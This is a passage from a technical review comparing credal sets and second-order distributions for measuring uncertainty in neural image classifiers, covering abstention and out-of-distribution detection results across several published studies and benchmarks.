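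The final class decision must also be the same for both representations. Otherwise they lead to different errors, and AUARC compares decision rules as well as uncertainty. Suppose three networks give the first of two classes a probability of 0.8 and a fourth gives it 0.05. The average, 0.61, favours the first class. A cautious user of the credal set might instead choose the class whose lowest probability across the networks is higher, which is the second, with 0.2 against 0.05. Wang and colleagues always report the class with the highest average probability.

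The credal set and the distribution also need to be tested on the same inputs and built from the same number of members, M. Contaminated images affect some scores more than others, as the Species example showed, and interval width depends on M. A credal set from ten dropout passes and a distribution from five networks would differ in representation, model and M, so a difference in their scores could not be attributed to the representation alone.

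The numerical precision of stored predictions can also affect the scores. Jaeger and colleagues found that 32-bit arithmetic rounds many very confident softmax outputs to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the failure AUROC of the plain softmax score from 0.859 to 0.949, a larger gain than many published differences between methods.

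A comparison needs several measures for each representation, because the result can depend on which two are paired. With two classes and three networks, WD, GH and MMI are identical, so a study that paired WD with GH would find no difference between the representations, while one that paired MI with GH on the same predictions could find a clear difference. Wang and colleagues use three measures for each representation, so readers can check whether results differ more between the representations than within each one.

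The last condition is to report how large the differences are. Wang and colleagues apply a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test to ten training runs for each pair of measures and each type of predictor, then count each significant win as +1 and each loss as −1 and sum these scores. If one measure leads in all ten runs, the p-value is about 0.001, however small the lead. On CIFAR-10, WD and GH have average AUARCs of 0.9823 and 0.9822, but their net wins are 28 and 20. At an accuracy of 95 per cent, a difference of 0.0001 would be 0.2 per cent of the range between random and perfect rejection.

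Each benchmark also involves 180 such tests, for thirty ordered pairs of measures and six types of predictor, so up to nine could be significant by chance even if no measures differed. Traub and colleagues correct for this in their comparison. Because all ten runs share one test set, the tests check whether a lead persists after retraining, but not whether it would persist on new photographs. Accuracy at a few realistic rejection rates is easier to interpret. If a user rejects 1,000 of 10,000 images, a difference of 0.0001 in accuracy on the rest is less than one error.

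## Experiments that apply both representations to the same predictions

An early comparison that held the predictions fixed used decision trees instead of neural networks. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification*, trained random forests of ten trees on data sets from the UCI repository. They scored each forest's uncertainty twice, once from a second-order distribution over its trees and once from a credal set.

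For the distribution, they weighted each tree by how probable it made the training labels and measured epistemic uncertainty with MI. For the credal set, they let each tree's prior weight vary between half and twice an equal share (0.05 to 0.2 with ten trees) and collected all the resulting weighted averages. This set, which they used instead of the hull or the intervals, is much smaller than the hull. If the three networks in the earlier blurred-photograph example had fitted their training data equally well, this rule would allow each network a weight between 1/6 and 2/3. The probability of cat would then range from 0.55 to 0.65, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for both the hull and the intervals.

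Shaker and Hüllermeier trained on 70 per cent of each data set and averaged the accuracy–rejection curves over 100 repetitions. When they rejected inputs by epistemic uncertainty, GH seemed to have an advantage over MI, while Hdiff performed poorly. When they rejected by total uncertainty, the highest entropy in the credal set did about as well as the entropy of the average prediction. They found this slightly surprising because the two scores are based on different principles. It is less surprising given that the credal set is small enough that no distribution in it is far from the average.

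The experiment has two weaknesses as a comparison of representations. Shaker and Hüllermeier used a default factor of two and did not vary it, although they expected it to matter a lot. They also used only one epistemic measure for the distribution, MI. GH and Hdiff were computed from the same credal sets, but one did better than MI and the other did worse, so the choice of formula mattered at least as much as the choice between a set and a distribution.

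### Six types of predictor and fourteen tests

Wang and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks. They trained variational inference networks, Monte Carlo dropout networks and the four types of ensemble ten times each, and computed all six measures from the same predictions. All the networks are ResNets, a standard design for image classifiers, with 18 layers for CIFAR-10 and 34 for the medical and ship images.

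Three of the five training sets are standard collections of small images with ten classes each. CIFAR-10 contains animals and vehicles, FMNIST contains clothing, and SVHN contains house numbers. For networks trained on one of these sets, the other two serve as OOD data, which gives six OOD tests.

The fourth training set, Camelyon17, consists of microscope slides of breast lymph nodes from five Dutch medical centres. The networks classify small tiles cut from the slides as tumour or normal tissue. Wang and colleagues trained them on 383,406 tiles from three centres that use the same make of scanner. They tested abstention on 109,060 further tiles from those centres and on 255,958 tiles from the other two centres, whose scanners come from different manufacturers. The test on the other two centres is closer to what a hospital would face when using a model developed elsewhere.

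The fifth, SeaShip, has six types of ship, such as container ships and fishing boats. It was made for locating ships in larger pictures, so Wang and colleagues cut out each ship with some of its surroundings and discarded the small crops. They also built two OOD sets. SeaShip-C contains the same test ships with noise, frost, fog, raindrops or altered contrast. It uses only six kinds of corruption, all of which had badly degraded ship detectors in earlier work. SeaShip-O contains ships from two other collections.

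SeaShip-O comes from a different source than the training data but may include some of the same classes, such as container ships. Its crops can also be smaller, because Wang and colleagues removed SeaShip crops with an area below 256 × 256 pixels but kept SeaShip-O crops down to 128 × 128. The networks take 224 × 224 images, so some of the OOD ships had to be enlarged, and the networks' outputs may reflect the resulting blur as well as the unfamiliar ships. This affects all six measures, so it complicates interpreting the AUROC values rather than comparing the representations.

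Wang and colleagues compare the measures by net wins, meaning significant wins minus significant losses. Each measure is compared with five others on six types of predictor, so its total lies between −30 and 30.

### Abstention

The table gives the average AUARC over all predictors and runs, with net wins in brackets.

| Test set | MI | LWV | WD | Hdiff | GH | MMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, same scanners | 0.9602 (−18) | 0.9625 (−5) | 0.9633 (21) | 0.9594 (−28) | 0.9633 (15) | 0.9633 (15) |
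| Camelyon17, other scanners | 0.9637 (−19) | 0.9669 (−6) | 0.9683 (30) | 0.9613 (−29) | 0.9680 (12) | 0.9680 (12) |
| SeaShip | 0.9887 (−18) | 0.9899 (−4) | 0.9904 (25) | 0.9848 (−30) | 0.9903 (19) | 0.9901 (8) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9807 (−18) | 0.9815 (−6) | 0.9823 (28) | 0.9764 (−30) | 0.9822 (20) | 0.9819 (6) |
| FMNIST | 0.9901 (−18) | 0.9910 (−6) | 0.9912 (25) | 0.9874 (−30) | 0.9912 (23) | 0.9911 (6) |
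| SVHN | 0.9950 (−16) | 0.9952 (5) | 0.9953 (22) | 0.9944 (−30) | 0.9953 (15) | 0.9953 (4) |

WD has the most net wins on all six test sets, so by this count a distribution measure is best for deciding when to abstain. Its average AUARC is at most 0.0003 higher than GH's, and on three test sets the two are equal to four decimal places.

Net wins exaggerate small leads because they hardly depend on the size of a difference. On SeaShip, WD gets the win for deep ensembles with an average AUARC of 0.9971 against 0.9970 for GH, although both have a standard deviation of 0.0005 across runs. A lead can count as a win even if one of the ten runs goes the other way by the largest margin, because the one-sided p-value is then 0.042, below the threshold of 0.05.

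On Camelyon17, the average AUARC is higher on slides from unfamiliar scanners than on slides from familiar ones because Monte Carlo dropout lowers the average for familiar scanners. Its AUARC there is 0.911 with WD, while the other five predictors lie between 0.966 and 0.977. The standard deviation across its ten runs is 0.12, so at least one run probably failed. For deep ensembles, AUARC instead fell from 0.976 to 0.962 when the scanner changed.

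Wang and colleagues also count net wins within each representation, where the maximum is 12. Among the distribution measures, WD has 11 or 12 on every test set except SVHN, where it has 8. Among the credal measures, Hdiff has −12 on every test set. For the slides from other scanners, their main table lists 10 for GH and 2 for MMI. This cannot be right, because GH and MMI are the same quantity when there are only two classes. The breakdown by predictor in their appendix lists 6 for each. For SeaShip, the main table lists 12 for GH and 0 for MMI, but the appendix lists 10 and 2.

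The order of the credal measures agrees with results from Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues on 59 smaller data sets with up to ten classes. When they rejected predictions by epistemic uncertainty, the average area was 87.1 per cent with GH, 79.5 with Hdiff and 86.8 with a measure that they prove is half of MMI. Halving every score does not change the order in which predictions are rejected, so the 86.8 also applies to MMI. Computing GH took 8.7 seconds per test set on average, and computing the half-MMI measure took 0.004 seconds.

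### What the weights add when there are two classes

Camelyon17 provides the cleanest comparison of the two representations in the study because it has only two classes, which makes the hull and the interval set identical, so the looseness of the intervals cannot affect the result. GH and MMI both equal the range of the predictions, and WD equals that range plus the gaps between the inner predictions. A difference between WD and GH therefore measures how much a user loses by keeping only the two most extreme predictions.

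| Predictor | LWV | WD | GH and MMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.9595 | 0.9620 | 0.9614 |
| Packed ensemble | 0.9715 | 0.9724 | 0.9722 |
| Masked ensemble | 0.9728 | 0.9738 | 0.9736 |
| Batch ensemble | 0.9730 | 0.9738 | 0.9735 |
| Variational inference | 0.9672 | 0.9685 | 0.9683 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.9573 | 0.9594 | 0.9592 |

These are the AUARC values on slides from other scanners. WD beats the range significantly for all six predictors, so the inner predictions contain some useful information, but using them raises AUARC by only 0.0002 to 0.0006. LWV also uses every prediction, but it does worse than the range in every row. Using the weights can therefore improve or worsen AUARC, depending on the formula.

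The gain is no larger for variational inference and dropout, which have ten inner predictions, than for ensembles, which have four or five. If the distribution of these predictions were very informative about errors, we would expect WD to benefit from more predictions. The comparison is loose because the predictors also differ in how they are trained and in how much their inner predictions disagree.

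### Out-of-distribution detection

The differences are larger when the networks have to recognise unfamiliar images. This table gives the average AUROC, again with net wins in brackets.

| Trained on, tested against | MI | LWV | WD | Hdiff | GH | MMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeaShip, SeaShip-O | 0.869 (−6) | 0.866 (−15) | 0.882 (19) | 0.852 (−30) | 0.886 (29) | 0.877 (3) |
| SeaShip, SeaShip-C | 0.825 (−11) | 0.830 (−13) | 0.851 (18) | 0.793 (−30) | 0.856 (30) | 0.846 (6) |
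| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.766 (−25) | 0.769 (−21) | 0.817 (18) | 0.780 (−8) | 0.830 (30) | 0.804 (6) |
| CIFAR-10, FMNIST | 0.864 (−11) | 0.847 (−30) | 0.873 (10) | 0.874 (17) | 0.880 (27) | 0.863 (−13) |
| FMNIST, SVHN | 0.915 (−8) | 0.903 (−27) | 0.932 (14) | 0.922 (−4) | 0.941 (30) | 0.927 (−5) |
| FMNIST, CIFAR-10 | 0.907 (3) | 0.894 (−28) | 0.913 (−2) | 0.931 (29) | 0.917 (12) | 0.909 (−14) |
| SVHN, FMNIST | 0.970 (13) | 0.957 (−30) | 0.970 (12) | 0.965 (−15) | 0.974 (29) | 0.967 (−9) |
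| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.977 (12) | 0.963 (−28) | 0.977 (12) | 0.965 (−20) | 0.981 (30) | 0.973 (−6) |

GH has the most net wins on seven of the eight tests. On the eighth, where networks trained on clothing images are tested on CIFAR-10 photographs, Hdiff comes first and leads GH by 0.013. GH's biggest lead over WD is about the same size and occurs when networks trained on CIFAR-10 are tested on house numbers. But on both ship tests, Hdiff loses significantly to every other measure with every type of predictor.

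The exception also qualifies two of Wang and colleagues' conclusions, that WD consistently outperforms MI and LWV and that GH is consistently the strongest credal measure. Both hold for the CIFAR-10 and SeaShip tests. But for clothing networks tested on CIFAR-10, MI has more net wins than WD, though its average AUROC is lower, and Hdiff has far more net wins than GH. For house-number networks, WD and MI have almost the same results.

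One way to compare the representations is to add up the net wins of each one's three measures. Comparisons within a representation cancel out, which leaves 54 comparisons between a credal measure and a distribution measure on each test. Credal sets lead on all eight OOD tests, by 28 net wins on CIFAR-10 against SVHN but by only 2 on SeaShip-O. Distributions lead on five of the six abstention tests, by 1 to 11. But these totals depend on which measures a study includes. LWV's poor results account for much of the credal lead in OOD detection, and Hdiff's poor results account for the credal deficit in abstention.

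### How large the effects are

The design makes it possible to compare the sizes of three effects: replacing the best distribution measure with the best credal measure, changing the measure within the same representation, and changing the predictor while keeping the measure. For each, the table shows the smallest and largest difference across the tests. The last row covers only CIFAR-10, Camelyon17 and SeaShip.

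| Change | Abstention (AUARC) | OOD detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| From WD to GH | 0 to 0.0003 | 0.003 to 0.013 |
| From best to worst distribution measure | 0.0003 to 0.005 | 0.013 to 0.052 |
| From best to worst credal measure | 0.0009 to 0.007 | 0.009 to 0.063 |
| From best to worst predictor, using GH | 0.009 to 0.066 | 0.040 to 0.188 |

In OOD detection, changing the measure within one representation makes about four times as much difference on average as moving from WD to GH. For CIFAR-10 networks tested on house numbers, replacing MI with WD raises AUROC by 0.052 while keeping the distribution as the representation. Replacing WD with GH raises it by a further 0.013.

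Wang and colleagues conclude that OOD detection reveals differences between representations more readily than abstention does. Part of this contrast arises because all the measures use the same classifier, whose high accuracy leaves AUARC little room to vary. To adjust for this, the gap between WD and GH can be divided by the gap between the best and worst of all six measures. The result is at most 4 per cent in the abstention tests and between 8 and 23 per cent in the OOD tests, so their conclusion still holds after this adjustment.

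The choice of predictor matters most on the ship images but not everywhere, as the AUROC values by predictor show.

| Predictor | SeaShip-O, Hdiff | SeaShip-O, GH | SVHN, MI | SVHN, GH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.9023 | 0.9240 | 0.7818 | 0.8445 |
| Packed ensemble | 0.9220 | 0.9403 | 0.7561 | 0.8191 |
| Masked ensemble | 0.8939 | 0.9235 | 0.7940 | 0.8463 |
| Batch ensemble | 0.8913 | 0.9161 | 0.7894 | 0.8435 |
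| Variational inference | 0.6841 | 0.7519 | 0.7435 | 0.8218 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.8162 | 0.8577 | 0.7292 | 0.8068 |

With GH, a deep ensemble reaches 0.924 on SeaShip-O and variational inference only 0.752. All four ensembles do better with Hdiff, the weakest measure on this test, than variational inference or dropout does with GH. No choice of measure or representation makes up for the weaker predictor. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN (the last two columns), the measure matters more than the predictor. Dropout is the weakest predictor there, but with GH it still does better than any of the ensembles with MI, so someone using dropout with MI would gain more by switching to GH than by training an ensemble and keeping MI.

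We cannot rank the methods in general from these differences between predictors. The number of predictions varies from four to ten, and Wang and colleagues say they included several predictors to make their comparison of representations more robust, not to compare ways of training. In ImageNet experiments by Hofman and colleagues, how the ensemble was built also seemed to affect abstention more than the representation did.

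### Whether the credal set explains the lead of GH

WD uses weighted predictions and measures distances, whereas GH uses an unweighted set and counts classes. Pairing measures that are built in similar ways can separate these two differences. WD and MMI both use total variation distance, and MI and Hdiff both subtract one entropy from another.

In the first pair, the distribution measure has more net wins on all fourteen tests. Its lead in OOD detection is 0.003 to 0.014 AUROC, about as large as GH's lead over WD. In the second pair, MI is ahead of Hdiff on all six abstention tests and on four of the eight OOD tests. Neither pair is evidence that discarding the weights generally improves a score. The case for credal sets in this study depends on GH, which has no counterpart among the three distribution measures.

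An invented example with four classes shows a difference between ensembles that affects GH but not MMI. Every network gives the first class a probability of 0.7, and the networks differ only in how they assign the remaining 0.3. In the first ensemble, one network puts it all on the second class, one puts it all on the third, and one splits it equally between those two. In the second ensemble, each of the three networks puts it all on a different one of the other three classes.

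| | MMI | GH |
|---|---|---|
| Two alternatives to the first class | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Three alternatives to the first class | 0.3 | 0.475 |

MMI is the same in both cases because at most 0.3 of the probability can move. GH multiplies that 0.3 by the logarithm of the number of classes that might receive it, which could be an advantage on unfamiliar images. Networks that misclassify a familiar image of a cat will often all label it a dog, but each may label an image of a house number as a different animal or vehicle.

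The results fit this account. GH does not outperform MMI on Camelyon17, where each class has only one alternative. On SeaShip and the ten-class collections, it leads MMI by at most 0.0003 in abstention but by 0.008 to 0.027 in OOD detection. GH is a single number, although Wang and colleagues attribute its performance to a "more expressive characterization", which they contrast with a single scalar summary. The number of alternatives is a more specific explanation, and one could test it directly by comparing how many different classes the networks favour on familiar and unfamiliar images.

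In the ten-class tests, the interval set can be much larger than the hull. The additional distributions raise GH and MMI by different amounts for different inputs, which could make either measure perform better or worse. Wang and colleagues did not compute the measures on the hull, so the intervals might be partly responsible for GH's lead and for MMI's loss to WD.

### Other explanations for the ranking

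Wang and colleagues suggest that WD does better than LWV because WD reflects how the predictions are arranged around a centre, while LWV is computed separately for each class and does not reflect the geometry of the space of probabilities. This cannot explain why WD has the higher AUARC for every predictor on Camelyon17. That dataset has two classes, so the space of probabilities is a line and LWV is twice the variance along it.

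Differences in sensitivity to outliers do not fully explain the results either. Suppose that on one input, one of five networks differs from the other four by g, and on another input, two networks differ from the other three by h. The range is the same for both inputs when g = h, LWV when g = 1.22h, and WD when g = 2h. LWV's sensitivity to a single outlying network is therefore between that of the other two measures, but it does worse than both in the tests.

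Rounding may contribute, because Wang and colleagues write LWV as the difference between two sums that are almost equal when the networks are confident. If two networks give a class probabilities of 0.99999 and 0.99998, the true LWV on a two-class task is 5 × 10⁻¹¹. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding the average alone can cause an error of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, several hundred times the true value. The range is 10⁻⁵, so rounding barely affects it. If they used 32-bit arithmetic, LWV would rank the most confident predictions, which count most in AUARC, almost at random. Recomputing LWV by averaging the squared deviations directly, which is mathematically equivalent, would show whether this happened.

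They also cite theoretical work to argue that WD satisfies key requirements better than MI and LWV do. The claim is reasonable for MI, whose value changes when all predictions shift by the same amount. It is doubtful for LWV. Sale and colleagues showed that LWV meets the same requirement about shifts as WD, and LWV does better than WD on the requirement about spread.

MI and Hdiff are the two worst measures for abstention on all six test sets, as expected from their sensitivity to disagreement near 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues rule out errors in the numerical search for the highest and lowest entropy as the cause of Hdiff's poor results, because it also does badly on Camelyon17, where both entropies can be calculated exactly.

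The same sensitivity can be useful in OOD detection. Networks that are almost certain about familiar images may become slightly less certain about unfamiliar ones without changing their prediction, and MI and Hdiff magnify such changes. This might explain why both measures do comparatively well in some tests with clothing and house numbers, but not why Hdiff comes first in one of these tests and close to last in others. Wang and colleagues do not specifically explain the exception.

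### How far the results extend

Wang and colleagues published the study in August 2026 in the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. The eight benchmarks mentioned in the abstract are the CIFAR-10, Camelyon17 and SeaShip tests. The appendix adds six more, which use networks trained on images of clothing and house numbers. The study seems to have no published reply or independent replication so far.

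The study covers one type of credal set, the interval set, and one family of image classifiers. Wang and colleagues excluded networks that output a Dirichlet distribution and random-set networks, which assign probability to groups of classes, because there is no general way to construct these representations from the predictions of an arbitrary ensemble. That is a sound reason in a controlled comparison, but it means the results concern credal sets computed after training, not networks trained to produce them.

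No task has more than ten classes. This matters most for GH, which provides the main evidence for credal sets but is impractical with many classes. If a user with a thousand classes can't use GH, the results on these smaller tasks suggest that WD would be a better choice than MMI, but nobody has shown that this order holds with so many classes. The study also doesn't test new classes that closely resemble the known ones.

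The abstention tests also lack a total-uncertainty baseline, so they do not show whether WD or GH would do better than the entropy of the average prediction. Results from Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that they might not. On data sets with up to ten classes, rejecting by aleatoric uncertainty gave an average area of 89.2 per cent and rejecting by total uncertainty gave 88.6, against 87.1 for the best epistemic measure. The gap of about two percentage points between the aleatoric and best epistemic measures is far larger than any difference between WD and GH in the abstention tests.

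## Benchmarks in which each method has its own training and measure

Researchers who propose a credal method usually compare a complete system, with its own training, rule for choosing a class and uncertainty score, against a deep ensemble. These comparisons include networks trained specifically to output credal sets and tasks with a thousand classes, both of which Wang and colleagues left out of their study of shared predictions. But when the credal system performs better, any of its parts could be the reason.

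### Credal sets from ordinary ensembles

The credal wrapper needs no training of its own. Kaizheng Wang, who is also the first author of the shared-prediction study, published it with other colleagues in 2025. The wrapper takes the predictions of an existing deep ensemble or Bayesian network and turns them into an interval credal set. To choose a class, it reduces the intervals to a single vector called the intersection probability. Each class receives its lower bound plus a share β of the width of its interval:

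p_k = L_k + β (U_k − L_k), with β = (1 − Σ L_k) / Σ (U_k − L_k)

The share, β, is the same for all classes and makes the probabilities sum to one. For the blurred photograph, the lower bounds sum to 0.7 and so do the widths, so β is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The resulting probabilities are (0.586, 0.229, 0.186), close to the average, (0.60, 0.23, 0.17).

The average prediction and the intersection probability can also favour different classes. With two classes, the intersection probability is the midpoint between the lowest and highest predictions. If nine networks give the first class a probability of 0.45 and a tenth gives it 0.75, the average is 0.48 and favours the second class, but the midpoint is 0.60 and favours the first, solely because of the tenth network.

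The wrapper's inventors report better OOD detection than with the deep ensembles and Bayesian neural networks that supply its predictions. The methods compared use the same networks but differ in how they choose a class and measure uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues describe the wrapper as scoring total uncertainty by the highest entropy in the set and epistemic uncertainty by Hdiff, whereas the usual scores for a deep ensemble are the entropy of the average prediction and MI.

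Credal ensembling is similar but uses the convex hull of the members' predictions instead of the intervals, and it predicts with their average. A user can discard a chosen share of the members farthest from the average before forming the hull, which limits the influence of a single bad network. Hofman and colleagues keep all the members because earlier work found that this gave the best results.

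### Networks trained to output sets

Credal deep ensembles, which Kaizheng Wang and others introduced in 2024, consist of networks that output a lower and an upper probability for each class. The loss comes from distributionally robust optimisation, a way of training models for test data that differ from the training data. The upper probabilities are trained on all examples in the usual way, while the lower ones are trained only on the examples with the highest losses, which stand in for a less favourable test set. The ensemble averages its networks' probability intervals. Wang and others report higher accuracy and better OOD detection than with deep ensembles, but they changed the output layer and the loss as well as the representation.

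A problem with this loss is that a large network can fit almost all of its training images. Both parts of the loss then approach zero, and the lower and upper probabilities meet. Löhr and colleagues observed this in their experiments, where the networks' credal sets shrank almost to single points.

*Random-Set Neural Networks* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict belief values for sets of classes as well as for single classes. The belief in a set is a lower bound on its probability, so the outputs together define a credal set. For ten classes, the network uses only the ten single classes and 20 larger sets out of the 1,024 possible subsets. To select the larger sets, the method uses a separate network to turn the training images into feature vectors and looks for classes whose vectors overlap, such as cars and trucks.

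During training, the target for a set is 1 if it contains the correct class and 0 otherwise, and the loss is binary cross-entropy for each set. This loss has the same problem as the interval networks. The expected loss for the set "cat or dog" is lowest when the output equals the probability that the image shows a cat or a dog. When all outputs are optimal, the belief in the pair equals the sum of the beliefs in cat and in dog, so the pair has no mass of its own and the credal set is a single point. The credal set has width only when some outputs are not optimal. Such deviations may still be more common on unfamiliar images, but the loss does not train the network to produce sets of the right width.

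Manchingal and colleagues compared the random-set network with a deep ensemble of five. The table shows AUROC in per cent.

| Trained on, tested against | Random-set network | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 94.91 | 93.84 |
| CIFAR-10, Intel Image | 97.39 | 94.25 |
| MNIST, FMNIST | 93.89 | 92.30 |
| MNIST, KMNIST | 96.75 | 95.81 |
| ImageNet, ImageNet-O | 60.38 | 55.37 |

These results provide little evidence about credal sets, because the score for the random-set network is not a credal measure. The score is the entropy of the pignistic probability, the vector obtained by dividing the mass of each set equally among its classes. For the blurred photograph this vector is (0.583, 0.233, 0.183), again close to the average. The random-set network was also more accurate than the ensemble on CIFAR-10, at 93.53 against 92.73 per cent.

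Manchingal and colleagues separately report the width of the credal set, measured as the gap between the upper and lower probability of the predicted class. The width averaged 0.007 on CIFAR-10 and 0.260 on SVHN, which clearly separates the two datasets. It averaged 0.238 on ImageNet and 0.272 on ImageNet-O, with standard deviations of about 0.27, so those two distributions must overlap heavily.

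The case for the method's speed also needs checking. The paper lists an inference time of 1.91 milliseconds for an ordinary network and 13,163.5 milliseconds for the ensemble, but running five such networks one after the other should take about ten milliseconds. The random-set network does need less computation than the ensemble, since it makes only one pass through one network, but the difference is about fivefold.

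### Methods that diversify the ensemble

Relative-likelihood ensembles are based on the idea, described in an earlier section, of keeping every model that fits the training data at least α times as well as the best one. To find such models, Löhr and colleagues first train one network as well as they can and treat it as the best-fitting model. They then give each of the other members a different target relative likelihood, with the targets spaced evenly between α and 1, and stop training each member when it reaches its target.

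The members also start far apart. Before training, each network has 100 added to one class score in its last layer, with a different class for each member, so every member is certain of its own class. With ten classes and ten members, the initial credal set contains all distributions, and it shrinks as the networks learn. In an ordinary ensemble, the members all begin near the uniform distribution and move apart. With a thousand classes and ten members, however, the initial interval set allows only ten classes to have any noticeable probability, so it no longer represents complete ignorance.

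Löhr and colleagues tested OOD detection with CIFAR-10 networks and scored all methods by Hdiff, so differences between the methods cannot be due to the measure. They compared their method only with other credal methods, not with a deep ensemble scored by MI. At α = 1, their method had a higher AUROC than the credal wrapper on clothing images (0.957 against 0.952) and a lower one on house numbers (0.948 against 0.957). On the other three test sets, the two methods differed by at most 0.002.

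Lower values of α made detection much worse. On house numbers, AUROC fell to 0.906 at α = 0.8, 0.739 at 0.4 and 0.582 at 0.2. Löhr and colleagues explain that poorly fitting members also disagree on familiar images, which hides the extra disagreement on unfamiliar ones. OOD detection therefore works best when the method admits only networks that fit as well as the best one. In practice, this is a deep ensemble with an unusual initialization.

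The fall is surprisingly large given how relative likelihood is defined. The likelihood is a product over all training images, so with 50,000 images, a network with a relative likelihood of 0.2 has an average loss only 0.00003 higher than the best network's. Such a small difference in training loss would hardly ruin a detector, so the stopping rule in the experiments was probably looser than the definition, for example because it used the likelihood per image.

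Credal Bayesian networks apply the classical idea of starting from several priors. Hofman and colleagues' version trains ten networks by variational inference, each with a different prior standard deviation. It averages 20 samples from each network and takes the convex hull of the ten averages as the credal set. The predicted class is the one whose lowest probability across the ten averages is highest. Averaging within each network removes the disagreement among its own samples, so the set reflects only differences between the networks.

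The paper that introduced credal Bayesian networks reports better uncertainty estimates than those of single Bayesian networks and ensembles of them. Its main comparison does not include an ordinary deep ensemble. The method is hard to reproduce. Hofman and colleagues found that the paper does not list its priors and that its code repository is empty, so they had to choose the ten priors themselves.

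### Evidential hybrids

Evidential networks output a Dirichlet distribution, but ordinary labels cannot train that distribution to represent epistemic uncertainty, as the section on theory explained. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) tries to avoid this problem by using only the Dirichlet's mean and representing epistemic uncertainty with a set of such means.

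They build on the posterior network, an evidential method that converts each image into a short vector and estimates how densely the training images of each class surround it. The density for class j, multiplied by the number of training images in that class, gives a virtual count n_j. The predicted probability of class j is then

(1 + n_j) / Σ_i (1 + n_i)

An image far from all training data has counts near zero, so its prediction is almost uniform. The credal version, CDEC, trains S posterior networks from different seeds and takes the convex hull of their predictions. If the total uncertainty is too high, it abstains and labels the cause as mainly aleatoric or epistemic. Otherwise it returns the smallest set of classes whose total probability is at least a chosen level, such as 0.9, under every distribution in the hull.

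For speed, CDEC uses an upper bound on total uncertainty instead of the exact value. The bound is the highest entropy of any member plus log₂ S, where S is the number of networks. Caprio and colleagues note that the method always abstains if there are at least as many networks as classes, because the bound then reaches the maximum possible entropy. A user with three classes can therefore train at most two networks.

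Discarding the counts causes a more serious problem. Suppose five networks with ten classes are given an image unlike anything in their training data, and all five respond as intended with a uniform prediction. The hull is then a single point with an entropy of 3.32 bits. Hdiff is zero, and the aleatoric part, 3.32, is more than half of the total of 5.64 given by the bound. CDEC therefore abstains but attributes this to aleatoric uncertainty, although the virtual counts showed that the networks had no relevant data. Real networks will rarely all give exactly uniform predictions, so their disagreement may still reveal unfamiliar images, but it shrinks as each network gets closer to the intended uniform prediction.

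The interval version, IDEC, uses a single posterior network and widens its prediction by a factor of 1 + d. If the network gives an event the probability P, the bounds are

lower = P / (P + (1 + d)(1 − P)), upper = (1 + d)P / ((1 + d)P + 1 − P)

With d = 1.58, a value from one of the paper's examples, a prediction of 0.7 becomes the interval from 0.47 to 0.86. For a fixed d, the width depends only on P, so the credal set has the same defect as a single softmax output: it is identical for two images with the same predicted probabilities, however different the evidence behind them.

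Caprio and colleagues report competitive accuracy and state-of-the-art out-of-distribution detection for both methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The underlying networks estimate densities, unlike those in an ordinary deep ensemble, so a lead over an ensemble could not be attributed to the credal set alone.

### The probly benchmark

Hofman and colleagues tested 23 methods with their software package. All the methods used the same base network on each data set, but each had its own training procedure, rule for choosing a class and uncertainty measure. They used ResNet-50 for ImageNet and ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, and repeated everything three times. Ensembles had ten members, while Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference used 100 samples.

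For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the near-OOD test uses CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes. The far-OOD result is an average over datasets of handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The table shows some of the methods, with the ImageNet results first.

| Method | AUARC | Near OOD | Far OOD | AUARC, CIFAR-10 | Near OOD, CIFAR-10 | Far OOD, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
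| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.993 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| Variational inference | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 | 0.982 | 0.828 | 0.835 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.987 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
| Posterior network | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.989 | 0.837 | 0.887 |
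| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.997 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Credal ensembling | 0.931 | 0.800 | 0.825 | 0.997 | 0.918 | 0.951 |
| Relative likelihood | 0.927 | 0.806 | 0.827 | 0.996 | 0.917 | 0.951 |
| Credal Bayesian network | 0.934 | 0.800 | 0.823 | 0.988 | 0.872 | 0.898 |
| Interval network (CreNet) | 0.921 | 0.754 | 0.755 | 0.988 | 0.753 | 0.812 |
| Efficient credal prediction | 0.860 | 0.644 | 0.678 | 0.988 | 0.616 | 0.600 |

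The best credal method beats the best distribution method on all four OOD results. On abstention, the deep ensemble leads by 0.001 on ImageNet and ties on CIFAR-10. However, the gap between the best and worst methods within each family is far larger than the gap between the two families' best methods. The next table gives the gaps within each family, including distribution methods that the table above omits.

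| Difference | AUARC | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, within distributions | 0.056 | 0.238 | 0.257 |
| ImageNet, within credal sets | 0.074 | 0.162 | 0.150 |
| ImageNet, between the two best | 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| CIFAR-10, within distributions | 0.109 | 0.645 | 0.708 |
| CIFAR-10, within credal sets | 0.009 | 0.302 | 0.352 |
| CIFAR-10, between the two best | 0 | 0.017 | 0.024 |

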